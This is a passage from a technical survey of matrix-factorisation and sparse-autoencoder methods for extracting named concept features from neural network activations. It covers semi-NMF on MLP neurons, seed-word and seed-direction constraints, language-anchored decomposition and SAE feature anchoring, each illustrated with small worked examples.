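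**Clipping** replaces negative entries with zero. P and Q become identical, so they can't be distinguished in any later step. Clipping also fails to preserve sums. The features (3, −1) and (0, 2) add up to (3, 1), but their clipped versions add up to (3, 2). Clipping removes values that the rest of the network uses, unlike a ReLU, which discards negative values before later layers receive them. The loss is small with GELU and potentially severe with gated MLPs. Ecco's *NMF*, a documentation page for a tool that displays the neuron activity of language models, includes code that clips because, according to a comment in the code, GPT-2 has small negative values.

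**Splitting** gives each neuron two columns, one for its positive part and one for the size of its negative part. Subtracting the second column from the first restores the original value. Each row keeps its length, but opposite rows become perpendicular and move closer together. A feature with weights u on the positive columns and v on the negative ones has direction u − v in the original space. Reconstructing A with these directions gives at most twice the squared error of the split fit. Splitting doubles the number of columns and prevents features from offsetting one another. For example, if one feature contributes +3 to a neuron and another −1, the neuron's value is 2. The split columns contain 2 and 0, but the two features add up to 3 and 1.

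**Semi-NMF** leaves A unchanged, which preserves every distance and direction, but it allows features to offset one another and loses some of the uniqueness of NMF. In the earlier example of "river", "shore", "loan" and "bank", it can replace the water feature (2, 0, 1) with (2, −1.5, 0.5) and keep the money feature (0, 3, 1). "River" is then two parts of the new feature plus one part money, although the money part is there only to cancel the new feature's negative entry. The other three rows also fit exactly with non-negative coefficients.

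Sparsity can help rule out such solutions. Parekh and colleagues penalise the sum of the coefficients and limit each feature to a length of at most one, because otherwise scaling the features up and the coefficients down would lower the penalty. With features of length one, the coefficients in the example add up to 15.3 for the original pair and 22.8 for the altered pair, so the original pair has the lower penalty. *Convex Efficient Coding* (2026) derives exact conditions for recovering the true factors in a related problem, a non-negative autoencoder. The result assumes that the data come from such factors, which nobody has established for language-model activations.

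### Semi-NMF on MLP neurons

Shafran and colleagues put tokens in columns and write their factorisation as ZY. In the notation used here, W is the transpose of Y and H is the transpose of Z. The aim is to minimise ‖A − WH‖², the sum of squared errors, with W non-negative. Their standard version starts from random values, uniform between 0 and 1 for W and normally distributed for H. (The main text of their paper swaps the two distributions, which would give W negative entries, but the appendix has them the right way round.)

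With W fixed, finding H is an ordinary regression with a closed-form solution:

H ← (WᵀW + λI)⁻¹WᵀA.

Here I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small positive constant that keeps the inverse stable if two features have nearly the same coefficients on every token.

With H fixed, the update for the coefficients is

W ← W ⊙ √{ ([AHᵀ]₊ + W[HHᵀ]₋) / ([AHᵀ]₋ + W[HHᵀ]₊) }.

The multiplication ⊙, the division and the square root all work entry by entry. [X]₊ keeps the positive entries of X and sets the rest to zero, while [X]₋ keeps the absolute values of the negative entries and sets the rest to zero. Half the gradient of the squared error with respect to W is WHHᵀ − AHᵀ. The numerator contains the terms that increase a coefficient, and the denominator contains those that decrease it. When the gradient is zero, the two are equal and the coefficient doesn't change.

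For the token P = (3, −1) and a single feature h = (1, −1), the dot product is 3 + 1 = 4, and the dot product of h with itself is 2. Starting from w = 1, the update multiplies w by √(4/2), which gives 1.41. The next step gives 1.68, and w approaches 2, the best value. For R = (−3, 1), the dot product with h is −4, so the numerator is zero and the new coefficient is zero. As with the topic model's multiplicative updates, the coefficient then stays at zero, even if h later changes to suit R.

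A third step makes the features sparse. In each row of H, the algorithm keeps the 1% of entries with the largest absolute values and sets the others to zero. In Llama-3.1-8B, whose MLPs have 14,336 neurons, this leaves about 143 neurons per feature. Shafran and colleagues keep 5% in the much smaller GPT-2. They describe 1% as the best setting for both detection and steering, but their figures support this only for steering. Keeping 10% gave a higher average detection score in four of the six Llama layers they tested, although these differences are small compared with the variation between features.

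The algorithm also rescales each column of W to length one and rescales the matching row of H to keep WH the same. This fixes the scale, which is necessary for any cap on coefficients, but it also makes coefficients smaller for features that occur more widely. A feature present at equal strength in exactly 100 tokens has coefficients of 0.1, while one present at equal strength in exactly 10,000 tokens has coefficients of 0.01, so a single cap would be stricter for the first.

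Fitting took an average of 3,325 passes from random starts and 1,484 from the centres of K clusters of tokens, with similar average scores. Different starts may still recover different features, and *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) classifies semi-NMF as unstable across repeated runs. An analyst who anchors a feature would therefore need to check whether it reappears from several starts.

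A row hₖ of H is a pattern over neurons. To find what it adds to the residual stream, one multiplies it by the MLP's output matrix:

fₖ = hₖM = Σⱼ Hₖⱼmⱼ.

If two neurons add (1, 0, 1) and (0, 2, −1), the feature (3, −1) maps to 3(1, 0, 1) − (0, 2, −1) = (3, −2, 4). The coefficients stay the same, because A ≈ WH implies AM ≈ W(HM). Shafran and colleagues steer with the resulting directions, which often match or outperform difference in means, a concept direction computed from labelled examples. The mapping can't generally be reversed. Llama's 14,336 neurons write to a residual stream of only 4,096 dimensions, so different neuron patterns can produce the same direction. A factorisation that fits the neuron activations closely may also fit the MLP's output less well, because neurons with longer output directions affect that output more.

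### Earlier factorisations of activations

NMF on activations began with image classifiers, where ReLU makes the entries non-negative. In 2018, Collins and colleagues' Deep Feature Factorization used it to find parts that recur across images. Fel and colleagues' CRAFT (2023) factorised the activations of image crops from one class at a time. *FACE* (2025) adds a term that aligns the reconstructed activations with the classifier's predictions, since a feature can look meaningful even if the classifier doesn't rely on it. For language models, Ecco provides NMF as a ready-made function with ten features by default. It joins the neurons of several layers into one row, so a feature can span layers. Its fixed random seed makes the result repeatable but does not show that it is stable.

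Semi-NMF removed the need to clip negative activations. Parekh and colleagues presented it as new to concept extraction when they applied it to multimodal models in 2024, but according to Barez and colleagues, Yun and colleagues had already factorised the hidden states of the language model BERT in a similar way in 2021. Shafran and colleagues factorised MLP neuron activations instead of hidden states and tested the features by steering. Suslik and colleagues then used the same method to locate a concept's features and remove them from MLP weights. For token embeddings, the vectors that represent a model's vocabulary before the first layer, they drop the non-negativity requirement. They keep only the largest 1% of each feature's coefficients by absolute value, so sparsity applies to the tokens rather than to the axes.

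### The number of features and the cost

The smallest possible reconstruction error never rises as the number of features, K, grows. With as many features as tokens, each token can be its own feature, so the fit can be perfect but useless. An analyst therefore can't choose K from the error on the fitted rows, and needs held-out text or a check on whether features reappear. Parekh and colleagues use 20 features for each chosen word. Shafran and colleagues try 100, 200, 300 and 400 on a dataset of 200 sentences about 20 labelled concepts. Detection generally improves with K, but in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B it gets worse, possibly because K exceeds the number of meaningful concepts there.

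K can take more than one value. Shafran and colleagues also factorise H, going from 400 features to 200, 100 and 50, which expresses narrow features as combinations of broader ones. For concept anchoring, K must be large enough for the free features to account for everything else in the text. If there are too few free features, an anchored feature may have to cover unrelated material to reduce the overall error.

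Shafran and colleagues limited their benchmarks to fewer than 500 features and left larger values to future work. Their method works on the whole table at once, and each pass includes two multiplications that take compute proportional to n × d × K. If their 200 sentences average 20 tokens, the Llama activations take up about 230 megabytes at four bytes per number. A hundred million tokens would need about 2.9 terabytes even at two bytes per number, and with 32,000 features, W would be larger still.

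An SAE doesn't need to store W, because its encoder computes the coefficients for a batch of tokens and can then discard them. Templeton and colleagues still had to divide their SAE among several accelerator cards and write special software to shuffle the activations. Semi-NMF has no encoder, so every new token requires a small optimisation with H fixed, but W records directly how much each feature contributes to every token in the fitted text. Shafran and colleagues suggest projected gradient descent as an alternative to multiplicative updates and cite earlier work on scaling up matrix factorisation, but they don't show that either makes thousands of features practical.

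The same group uses a different model at a larger scale in *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026). The model divides the residual stream into as many as 32,000 regions, each with a centre and ten directions of local variation, and is trained on 100 million activations. The weights on the centres are non-negative, but the amounts of local variation can have either sign, so the results show that an unsupervised decomposition can reach this size but not that semi-NMF can.

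## Applying the two constraints to activations

No published work appears to use seed words to constrain a factorisation of network activations the way Ebrahimi and Peltonen constrain their topics. Such work would be easy to miss, because researchers in topic modelling, computer vision and interpretability use different names for similar operations. The closest published methods work on images and use labels or another model as guidance.

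### Published relatives

*Disentangling Latent Embeddings with Sparse Linear Concept Cones (SLiCC)* (Li, Phan and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the prevalence constraint. Li and colleagues factorise image embeddings (one vector per image) from the vision model DINOv2 and from CLIP, which represents images and text in the same space. Every image has labels from a short list of concepts such as "animal", and each concept has its own group of directions. They minimise the squared reconstruction error with non-negative coefficients, and set a concept's coefficients to zero in every image that lacks its label. This is semi-NMF with a cap of zero and labels instead of seed words.

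Li and colleagues tested the result by searching for similar images. Given a photograph of a dog and the concept "animal", the method should return other dogs, although the training labels did not distinguish dogs from other animals. With the largest of three CLIP models and photographs from the MS COCO dataset, the retrieval score was 0.785 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.694 for a search with the whole embedding. A version with a trained encoder scored 0.810, but only 0.664 when the coefficients could be negative. They also replaced the human labels with labels predicted by CLIP. Without an encoder, the method then scored 0.693, no better than the whole embedding, although the predicted labels still helped with the easier task of finding any animal.

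Seed words would also be an imperfect substitute for labels, because a text can easily be about medicine without containing the word "doctor", whereas a missing "animal" label is good evidence that a picture contains no animal. The method also has no free features, so anything in a picture that the labels leave out must either distort the labelled directions or remain as error.

*Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (Akash, Bhusal et al., 2026) goes further and fixes all the coefficients in advance. For each of an image classifier's classes, a language model proposes 25 short phrases, such as "pointy ears" for a cat. CLIP then scores how well each phrase matches each region of an image. These scores become W, and only H remains to be fitted. The method was evaluated by deletion score, which measures how much the classifier's performance drops when its most important concepts are removed.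 On 500 ImageNet classes it scored 0.902, compared with 0.507 when the coefficients were learned from the same activations, as in ordinary NMF. The unnamed features of *FACE* reached 0.939, however, so a high score does not require names. For a new image, the method recomputes the coefficients from the activations alone, so the "pointy ears" feature can be active in a region where CLIP would find no ears.

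For language models, the semi-NMF of Shafran and colleagues uses no guidance. Barez and colleagues describe it as competitive with SAEs in small evaluations, but say that even this version has had little testing at scale. Below, we therefore derive what the two constraints would mean for activations and where they would fail, but we can't derive how well they would work in a real model.

### Which coefficients to cap

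The prevalence constraint carries over directly because it applies to rows. It requires Wᵢₖ ≤ W_max for every anchored feature k and every row i in I₀, which is now the set of rows of A without a seed word.

When the rows are tokens, the analyst must decide which ones count as containing a seed word. One option is to exempt only the seed tokens from the cap. The anchored feature can then be strongly active only on tokens such as "doctor", so the fit may find the network's representation of that word and miss the subject of medicine. Exempting every token in a passage that contains a seed word is safer. If ten passages of 200 tokens each mention a doctor once, this raises the number of exempt tokens from 10 to 2,000. Many of them will be words like "the", but the exemption allows the feature to be strongly active on them without requiring it. Most language models process text from left to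 right, so activations at tokens before "doctor" don't depend on that word, but those tokens may already be about medicine.

The search for seed words should use the original text, since a model may split a long word into several tokens. The list can also be built automatically. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) collects every token that appears in a set of texts about a concept and never in a set of neutral texts, separately for each model's tokens. With a few hundred texts on each side, such a list will include some ordinary words that the neutral texts happen to lack, and each of these words exempts passages unrelated to the concept.

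As in the topic model, we can enforce the cap directly by starting the capped coefficients at zero if the cap is zero, or by clipping them after each update if it is positive. The semi-NMF update minimises a different upper bound on the error, of the form aw² − c log w for each coefficient w. This bound also has a single minimum, so clipping still cannot increase the error if the previous coefficients respected the cap.

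### Seed neurons and squared weights

The seed-share constraint has to change because the columns of A are no longer words. One option is to list neurons as seeds instead. *On a Guided Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* allows this in principle, since its seed vectors can refer to any kind of column, but its experiments use only newsgroup posts and tweets.

To find seed neurons, an analyst could compare each neuron's average activation on inputs with and without seed words and keep those with the largest positive differences. The comparison is necessary because some neurons are active on almost everything. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026), which scores single transformer dimensions using labelled anchor tokens, points out that without such a baseline, dimensions that are positive for most of the vocabulary would dominate comparisons between tokens. Its unsupervised procedure also splits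 the neighbourhood of each seed token into several concepts, because a token has several senses and belongs to several groups. Seed neurons chosen with the word "bank" would likewise mix the financial sense with the river sense.

S is now a set of seed neurons. The original share, a ratio of summed weights, works only if no weight is negative. For example, suppose neuron 1 is the only seed neuron and a feature has weights (0.1, 5, −5). The 5 and −5 cancel, so the seed share is 0.1/0.1, or 100%, although neuron 1 contributes almost nothing to the feature. For (3, −2, 0) the share is 300%, and for (1, 2, −3) it is undefined because the weights sum to zero. Semi-NMF produces features with negative weights, so the fit could satisfy the constraint by adjusting only the weights of non-seed neurons.

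Squaring the weights prevents this cancellation:

qₖ = Σⱼ∈S Hₖⱼ² / Σⱼ Hₖⱼ² ≥ θ_min.

This share lies between 0 and 1, and it reaches 1 only if all the weight is on seed neurons. For (0.1, 5, −5) it is 0.0002. Squaring discards the sign, so a feature that is strongly negative on the seed neurons would pass. The weights on seed neurons should therefore also be non-negative.

There is no particular reason to use the topic model's threshold of 0.4 here. A topic with weights 3 and 1 on seed words and 4 and 2 on other words has a summed share of 0.4, but its squared share is 10/30, or about 0.33. In a large network, even a much lower threshold would be hard to meet. In an MLP of Llama-3.1-8B, a random direction has an average squared share of 0.0007 on any ten neurons.

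Seed neurons make most sense for MLP activations, whose axes are not arbitrary. Polysemantic neurons remain a problem, because a feature can satisfy the limit by using a seed neuron for a meaning other than the intended concept.

### Seed directions

A direction can replace the list of neurons. Let u be a vector of length one that points roughly towards the concept. The seed share of a feature h is then

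q = (h·u)² / ‖h‖², with h·u > 0,

which is the squared cosine of the angle between h and u. A single seed neuron is the special case in which u lies along one axis. If someone rotates the coordinate system of A and computes u again from the rotated activations, u rotates with it and q stays the same. This version therefore works in the residual stream as well.

An obvious choice for u is the difference in means, which is the average activation on inputs with a seed word minus the average on inputs without one, scaled to length one. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* computes such directions from the residual stream, using 243 positive and 243 neutral examples per concept, all labelled by concept. When inputs are sorted by seed words instead, some inputs without a seed word will still contain the concept, which weakens the contrast.

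The threshold θ_min determines how much the factorisation can add. At 1, every anchored feature equals u, so there is no need to fit them. At 0.4, a feature can lie up to about 51 degrees from u. Two anchored features can then be perpendicular to each other, so the fit can divide a concept into parts, as Ebrahimi and Peltonen wanted for their topics.

This limit can be enforced in one step, by replacing any unit-length anchored feature that falls below the threshold with √θ_min u + √(1 − θ_min) v, where v is the unit vector along the part of the feature perpendicular to u. The replacement is the closest unit vector that satisfies the limit. Unlike clipping W, this step can increase the reconstruction error.

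### A shared coefficient matrix

The seed words can also stay as words if the model has to explain the text along with the activations. Let V be a table of word counts for the same inputs as A. A joint factorisation approximates both tables with a single coefficient matrix:

A ≈ WH and V ≈ WG,

by minimising ‖A − WH‖² + ρ‖V − WG‖². Each feature k now has a direction hₖ in activation space and a row of non-negative word weights in the matrix G. The seed-share constraint applies to this second row in its original form, Σⱼ∈S Gₖⱼ / Σⱼ Gₖⱼ ≥ θ_min, where S is again the set of seed words. If a feature is active in an input, it contributes to both the activations and the expected words, and this is what connects the direction to the name.

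The algebra is familiar from semi-supervised NMF, an older method, described in *On a Guided Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, that factorises data and class labels with shared coefficients. According to *Applying non-negative matrix factorization with covariates to label matrix for classification* (2025), most other supervised variants use labels only indirectly, through penalties or constraints. In *Multi-aspect Matrix Factorization based Visualization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Saini and Papalexakis use a shared factor to factorise the pixels of images together with a neural network's activations at several layers, so that each component has a pattern of pixels, a pattern of neurons and a list of images. *A Peek Into the Hidden Layers of a Convolutional Neural Network* (2018) uses a similar coupled model. Neither uses seed words, and Saini and Papalexakis name the components by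 looking at the images in which each is strongest. The closest precedent with words is *Scoup-SMT* (2013), from neuroscience, which jointly factorises brain activity recorded for a set of words and a table of those words' semantic properties.

Placing the tables side by side turns the problem into an ordinary factorisation, [A, √ρV] ≈ W[H, √ρG], in which only the H part may have negative entries. The rows of A and V must match. When the rows of A are tokens, each token has only one word, so its counts give little information about the subject of the passage. Copying the passage's counts to each token would push all its tokens towards the same coefficients. A better option is V ≈ MWG, where each row of V contains the word frequencies of one passage and M averages the coefficients of its tokens. The tokens can then have different coefficients as long as their average fits the passage.

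The weight ρ controls which table determines the features. At ρ = 0, the words have no influence on W or H. Any row of G can satisfy the seed share without increasing the objective, so the constraint does nothing, and fitting G afterwards only names features that the activations alone determined. A very small ρ only affects the choice between solutions that fit the activations about equally well.

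As ρ grows without limit, W depends only on the text. The result is a topic model, and the directions in H come from regressing the activations on the topic amounts, which gives H = (WᵀW)⁻¹WᵀA if that inverse exists. This regression gives a direction for any topic, whether or not the network represents that topic as a unit. Even a network with random weights would yield such directions, because its activations also depend on the words in the input.

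Useful values of ρ lie somewhere in between, but no published result shows where. The effect of a given value also depends on the scale of the activations. Saini and Papalexakis add their reconstruction errors without weights, so tables with more or larger entries count for more. If each error is divided by the sum of the squared entries in its table, equal relative errors count equally at ρ = 1.

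### Four inputs and two subjects

A small invented example shows what each constraint can and cannot do. Four inputs have activations on three neurons, and their texts use three words:

| Input | Activations | "doctor" | "patient" | "match" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | (2, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| x₂ | (2, 2, 2) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₃ | (2, 1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| x₄ | (0, 2, 4) | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The true features are medicine, (2, 1, 0), and sport, (0, 1, 2). The inputs x₁ and x₃ are purely medical, x₂ is medicine plus sport, and x₄ is twice the sport feature. The only seed word is "doctor", which occurs in x₁ and x₂. The cap therefore applies correctly to x₄ and mistakenly to x₃.

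Without a cap, two features fit the activations exactly, and for non-negative features this solution is unique up to order and scale. If medicine is the anchored feature and the cap is zero, the coefficient of medicine in x₃ must be zero, so only sport can be used to reconstruct x₃. The best coefficient for sport is (x₃·sport)/‖sport‖² = 1/5, which leaves a squared error of 4.8 out of ‖x₃‖² = 5.

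Refitting the directions lowers the error only slightly, to 4.74, which is the minimum for two non-negative features. The fit reaches this by adding a small amount of medicine to the sport feature. The anchored feature remains exactly medicine, so the cap doesn't distort its direction in this case, but the fitted coefficients don't show that x₃ is medical.

Adding a third feature removes the error but leaves the anchored feature undetermined. If the two free features are medicine and sport, they can reconstruct all four inputs, so the anchored feature is not needed. It may duplicate medicine, with the anchored copy used for x₁ and x₂ and the free copy for x₃. It may also be active only in x₂, either as the mixture (2, 2, 2) or as a second copy of sport. Its coefficient could also be zero everywhere. All of these fits satisfy the cap and have zero error.

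The same thing can happen at any scale. A free feature can do everything that an anchored feature can, and the cap does not apply to it. Once there are enough free features to explain the activations, using the anchored feature for its concept does not lower the reconstruction error.

A sparsity penalty would make the choice worse here because it favours the mixture. With all features scaled to length one, the coefficients add up to 13.4 if the anchored feature is medicine and 12.4 if it is the mixture, because representing x₂ with one mixed feature takes a smaller coefficient sum than using two separate ones.

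The seed share is needed here. Inputs with "doctor" have average activations (2, 1.5, 1), and the others have (1, 1.5, 2). The difference is (1, 0, −1), so neuron 1 is the natural seed neuron, and the seed direction is (1, 0, −1)/√2. For the joint factorisation, the last column of the table below gives the smallest squared error on the word counts among fits that reproduce the activations exactly.

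| Anchored feature | Squared share on neuron 1 | Squared share on seed direction | Word-count error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine (2, 1, 0) | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Mixture (2, 2, 2) | 0.33 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Sport (0, 1, 2) | 0 | 0.40, wrong sign | 0.5 |

With a threshold of 0.4, all three repairs select medicine. The seed direction only barely selects it, and without the condition on the sign it would also accept sport. It points as much away from sport as towards medicine, because x₃ counts as an input without the concept and the strongest sport input is also in that group. A mean over thousands of inputs would be less sensitive to any single input, but the same bias would occur if passages without "doctor" were more often about sport.

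None of the repairs removes the free copy of medicine, and the joint factorisation even encourages it. Two copies, one for medicine with the word "doctor" and one for medicine without it, can account for the word's absence from x₃, which a single medicine feature with equal amounts in x₁, x₂ and x₃ cannot. The division of x₁ and x₂ between the copies also remains partly arbitrary. The seed share can give the anchored feature the right direction, but the fitted coefficients still depend on the seed list.

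### The scale loophole

As in the topic model, a positive cap has no effect unless something fixes the scale of the features. Suppose W_max is 0.1 in the example. If medicine has length one, the error of x₃ with the true directions falls only from 4.8 to 4.38. But if the anchored feature is (20, 10, 0), 0.1 times it is (2, 1, 0), and the fit is perfect. A cap of zero works at any scale, because zero times any feature is zero.

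The solution is to rescale every row of H to length one, and adjust W to match, before applying the cap. Saini and Papalexakis offer a similar normalisation option. Shafran and colleagues normalise the columns of W instead, which is unsuitable here because a feature that is widespread enough would satisfy the cap automatically.

If each feature has length one, its coefficient is the length of its contribution to the input. If the rows of A also have length one, setting the cap W_max to 0.1 limits each contribution to a tenth of the input's length. W_max then means the same thing across layers and models.

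The joint factorisation has a second version of the loophole. An anchored feature can have a coefficient of 0.01 in x₁ and x₂ and a weight of 100 on "doctor" in G. It then accounts for every occurrence of "doctor" and has a seed share of 100%. Its effect on the activations is so small that it can point in any direction, even towards sport, while adding at most 0.0002 to the error. An upper limit on the total of each row of G prevents this. If the total cannot exceed 1, the feature needs a coefficient of at least 1 to account for one "doctor", and a wrong direction then adds noticeable error. In the example, every exact fit of both tables with three non-negative features has medicine as the anchored direction, but without the limit on G, fits with a wrong direction can come arbitrarily close to exact.

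### The procedure

The following version uses semi-NMF with a seed direction, which needs the fewest extra choices. The analyst has to choose K, W_max and θ_min, since no experiment has established good values for them.

1. Choose a layer, run the model on a collection of passages and store one row of activations per token. Do not centre the columns. Scale each row to length one. Keep some passages out of the fit for later tests.
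2. Write the seed list and search the original text for it. Put every token from a passage without a seed word into I₀.
3. Compute the seed direction u as the difference between the mean of the rows outside I₀ and the mean of the rows in I₀, scaled to length one.
4. Choose K and the number of anchored features. Start the free features at random and the anchored ones at u plus a little noise, all with length one. Start W with positive values, but give the capped coefficients values no higher than W_max.
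5. With W fixed, update H by regression. Scale its rows to length one and multiply the columns of W to match. Move any anchored feature that violates the seed share back to its limit.
6. With H fixed, update W and clip the capped coefficients at W_max. Compare the error with that of the previous pass, and keep the new values only if it has fallen. Li and colleagues describe a similar check for their own updates, which guarantees that the error never rises, although they leave it out in practice.
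7. Repeat steps 5 and 6 until the error stops falling. Then repeat the whole fit from several random starts and compare the anchored features.
8. Look for free features that point in nearly the same direction as an anchored one. Drop such a copy, or treat the two as parts of the same concept.
9. Remove the cap, hold H fixed and compute the coefficients of all inputs again by non-negative least squares, which finds the best non-negative amounts for each row. *CRAFT* (2022) scores new images in this way.

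The last two steps correct the mistake about x₃. Once the free copy of medicine is gone and the cap no longer applies, x₃ receives a full unit of medicine even though it never mentions a doctor. All the coefficients have to be computed together. If x₄ is compared with medicine alone, it appears to contain 0.4 units of medicine, because medicine and sport both use neuron 2. When sport is also available, the amount of medicine is zero.

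The joint factorisation replaces the seed direction in steps 3 to 6 with word counts and the matrix G, and adds the limit on the rows of G to the other constraints. The final scoring should use only the activations. Otherwise the word "doctor" itself would raise the coefficient of medicine, and a high score would no longer be evidence about the network.

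## Other ways to tie a feature to a name before fitting

The seed-word constraints let an anchored feature take any direction within its limit, and any amount in a text that contains a seed word. Published methods leave the fit less freedom. Some fix the coefficients W, so that each column has a name before fitting begins, and others fix some or all of the directions in H. A third approach trains selected latents of an SAE to match labels.

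### Fixed coefficients

Language-Anchored Decomposition (LAD), a method by Akash and colleagues, fixes W using CLIP's scores for phrases that a language model proposes for each class. LAD removes phrases that contain the class name, ranks the rest by how well CLIP matches them to pictures of the class, and drops near-duplicates. To find where in a picture a phrase applies, LAD draws a small red circle at one position of a grid and passes the marked picture to CLIP. The coefficient in W for that position and phrase is the cosine between CLIP's vectors for the marked picture and for a text such as "a photo of pointy ears". A 7 × 7 grid gives 49 rows of W per picture.

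The fit then minimises ½‖A − WH‖² over non-negative H. With W fixed, this problem is convex, so every local minimum is a global minimum, and the solution is unique if the columns of W are linearly independent. LAD therefore does not depend on random starting values, unlike NMF and SAEs. The fit takes 0.03 seconds per class, but preparing the phrases and scores takes about 20 seconds more.

To test the anchor, Akash and colleagues fitted W as well, which turns LAD into ordinary NMF. Accuracy, the share of pictures for which the classifier makes the same prediction from the reconstructed activations as from the original ones, was 1.000 for both methods. The insertion score, which measures how well the prediction recovers as the top-ranked features are put back, fell only from 0.973 to 0.942, but the deletion score fell from 0.902 to 0.507. NMF's attributions were therefore less faithful, because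 removing the features it ranked highest often left the prediction unchanged.

The accuracy figure is weak evidence for either version. Each fit covers pictures of a single class, and replacing every picture's activations with the class average would often leave the predicted class unchanged.

The fall in the deletion score is more informative, but it doesn't show that the names caused the difference. CRAFT also learns its coefficients without names and scores 0.808, and FACE outscores LAD. Fixing the coefficients restricts the fit regardless of what they mean, and Akash and colleagues use this restriction to explain a result on MobileNetV3, a small network. LAD scored 0.946 there, while CRAFT and FACE became unstable and averaged 0.804 and 0.781. The researchers report ablations that remove the anchor or change the number of phrases, but none that swap the phrases for unrelated ones. If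 "wooden oars" worked as well for cats as "pointy ears", the benefit would come from the restriction and not from the language.

### Whose concept does the name describe?

A name taken from CLIP may describe only what CLIP represents, not what the classifier does. Suppose a classifier represents ears but not whiskers, and its ear activity in three regions is 2, 1 and 0. CLIP scores the same regions 1, 1 and 0 for "whiskers". If "whiskers" is the only phrase on the list, the regression gives its direction (1·2 + 1·1)/(1² + 1²) = 1.5 units of ear activity, so an ear feature gets the name "whiskers". If the list also contains "ears", with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the best fit assigns all the activity to "ears" and none to "whiskers". The classifier's activations can therefore correct a name, but only if the list contains a better one. CLIP also helps choose the list, so a concept that the classifier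 uses but CLIP handles badly may never get onto it.

Akash and colleagues argue that the classifier determines which concepts remain. As evidence, they compare the scores on 50 pictures before and after fitting. CLIP's original scores are fairly uniform across phrases, whereas the coefficients recomputed from the classifier's activations vary widely. However, non-negative least squares tends to produce a few large values and many near zero with almost any set of directions, so random names might well show the same pattern.

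In two further tests by Akash and colleagues, some named features were active in the wrong parts of the image. On photographs of skin lesions, the named features lay mostly along the border of the lesion, although a dermatologist would look at the texture inside it. The deletion score was 0.418, compared with 0.954 on photographs of the retina. On a vision transformer, "large ears" covered an elephant's whole head, and "cold blooded", proposed for a crocodile, was active on the surrounding rocks and water. Reconstruction preserved 98% of the transformer's predictions, but the deletion score was only 0.02. Akash and colleagues warn against reading much into that score, because the transformer predicts from a separate summary token that the deletions leave unchanged. The misplaced maps are harder to dismiss, and they matter here because most language models are also transformers.

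For text, a language model could replace CLIP by rating each passage for "medicine", and the ratings would form W. The same doubt would apply to this method, and it also applies to a joint factorisation that gives the text all the weight.

### Fixed directions

The opposite choice is to fix H and fit only W. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) does this for every feature. Its directions are CLIP's vectors for one- and two-word phrases such as "coffee" and "birthday party", and it describes each embedding as a sparse, non-negative combination of them. Image classification is nearly as accurate with the reconstructions as with the original embeddings, but the reconstructions do not point in the same direction as the originals. The paper interprets this to mean that the words capture the meaning in an embedding and miss its non-semantic part. The missing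 part could also contain meaning that isn't needed for these classification tasks.

The fixed vocabulary makes embeddings easy to compare, since the columns of W always have the same names. *What Does Prompt Learning Change?* (2026) uses this vocabulary to compare CLIP's text embeddings before and after prompt tuning, but does not intervene on the named components to check whether they affect the output. The approach works because CLIP places words and images in one space. An intermediate layer of a language model has no ready-made direction for each word, so someone would first have to find them.

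*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) introduces feature anchoring, which needs directions for only a few concepts. It ties some of an SAE's latents to those directions and trains the rest as usual.

### Why reconstruction doesn't identify features

Feature anchoring responds to a theorem about SAEs and related models. Assume that every activation vector is a sum of true features, a = Σ x_d w_d, where the n directions w_d have length one and the amounts x_d are non-negative and usually zero. Encoder and decoder directions are eₖ and hₖ, as before, with no offsets, and σ is the rule that either keeps a latent's value or sets it to zero. If features rarely occur together, the reconstruction error is approximately

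Σ_d M_d ‖w_d − Σₖ σ(eₖ·w_d) hₖ‖²,

where M_d reflects how often and how strongly feature d occurs alone. Tang and colleagues prove that this expression is zero exactly when the SAE rebuilds every feature perfectly on its own. The condition constrains the output and not the individual latents, so many different sets of latents can satisfy it.

Two true features, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are enough to show the problem. If the encoder directions are (2, 1) and (1, 2) and the decoder directions are (2/3, −1/3) and (−1/3, 2/3), the input (1, 0) activates the latents at strengths 2 and 1, and the decoder returns 2(2/3, −1/3) + (−1/3, 2/3) = (1, 0). The input (0, 1) activates them at strengths 1 and 2 and is also reconstructed exactly, as is every non-negative mixture of the two inputs. The error is zero, yet both latents respond to both features and neither decoder direction matches a feature. In a similar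 demonstration with four features, Tang and colleagues trained a model to near-zero error, but its directions matched none of the features.

Sparsity removes some of these solutions. In the example, the penalty from the standard SAE objective is 2.24 for the input (1, 0), compared with 1 for the true features. Allowing only one active latent per input would also help, because a single latent can reconstruct a feature only if its decoder direction is parallel to that feature. The theorem covers only reconstruction, so an objective with a sparsity penalty allows fewer solutions than the theorem implies. But the penalty also has faults, such as favouring absorption.

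Training can also stop at a poor solution. Tang and colleagues give an example in which one latent responds to both (1, 0) and (0, 1) and reconstructs each as (½, ½), while a second latent never activates. As long as the same latents stay active, changing only the encoder or only the decoder cannot reduce the error, even though a perfect solution exists.

The theorem's approximation holds in a narrower range than its stated condition suggests. If each of the n features is absent from at least a fraction S of the inputs, the approximation is off by at most n²(1 − S)²C, where C is the largest squared error on any input. The stated condition is 1 − S ≤ 1/n, or at most one active feature on the average input. At that limit the bound equals C, which gives no information. In the two-feature example, mixtures are also exact, so the conclusion about multiple solutions doesn't depend on this bound.

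### Anchoring some latents

To reduce the number of solutions, Tang and colleagues choose k known directions uᵢ and add the penalty

λ Σᵢ (‖eᵢ − uᵢ‖² + ‖hᵢ − uᵢ‖²)

over the first k latents. With a large λ, this resembles a seed-share constraint with θ_min close to 1, since the feature can hardly move away from its given direction.

An anchor can also help the other latents. If one latent in the example has its encoder and decoder directions fixed at (1, 0), it is inactive on (0, 1). The second latent must then rebuild (0, 1) alone, which forces its decoder direction to be correct. Spare latents weaken this effect because, with a third latent, the incorrect directions (1, ½) and (−1, ½) can rebuild (0, 1) together.

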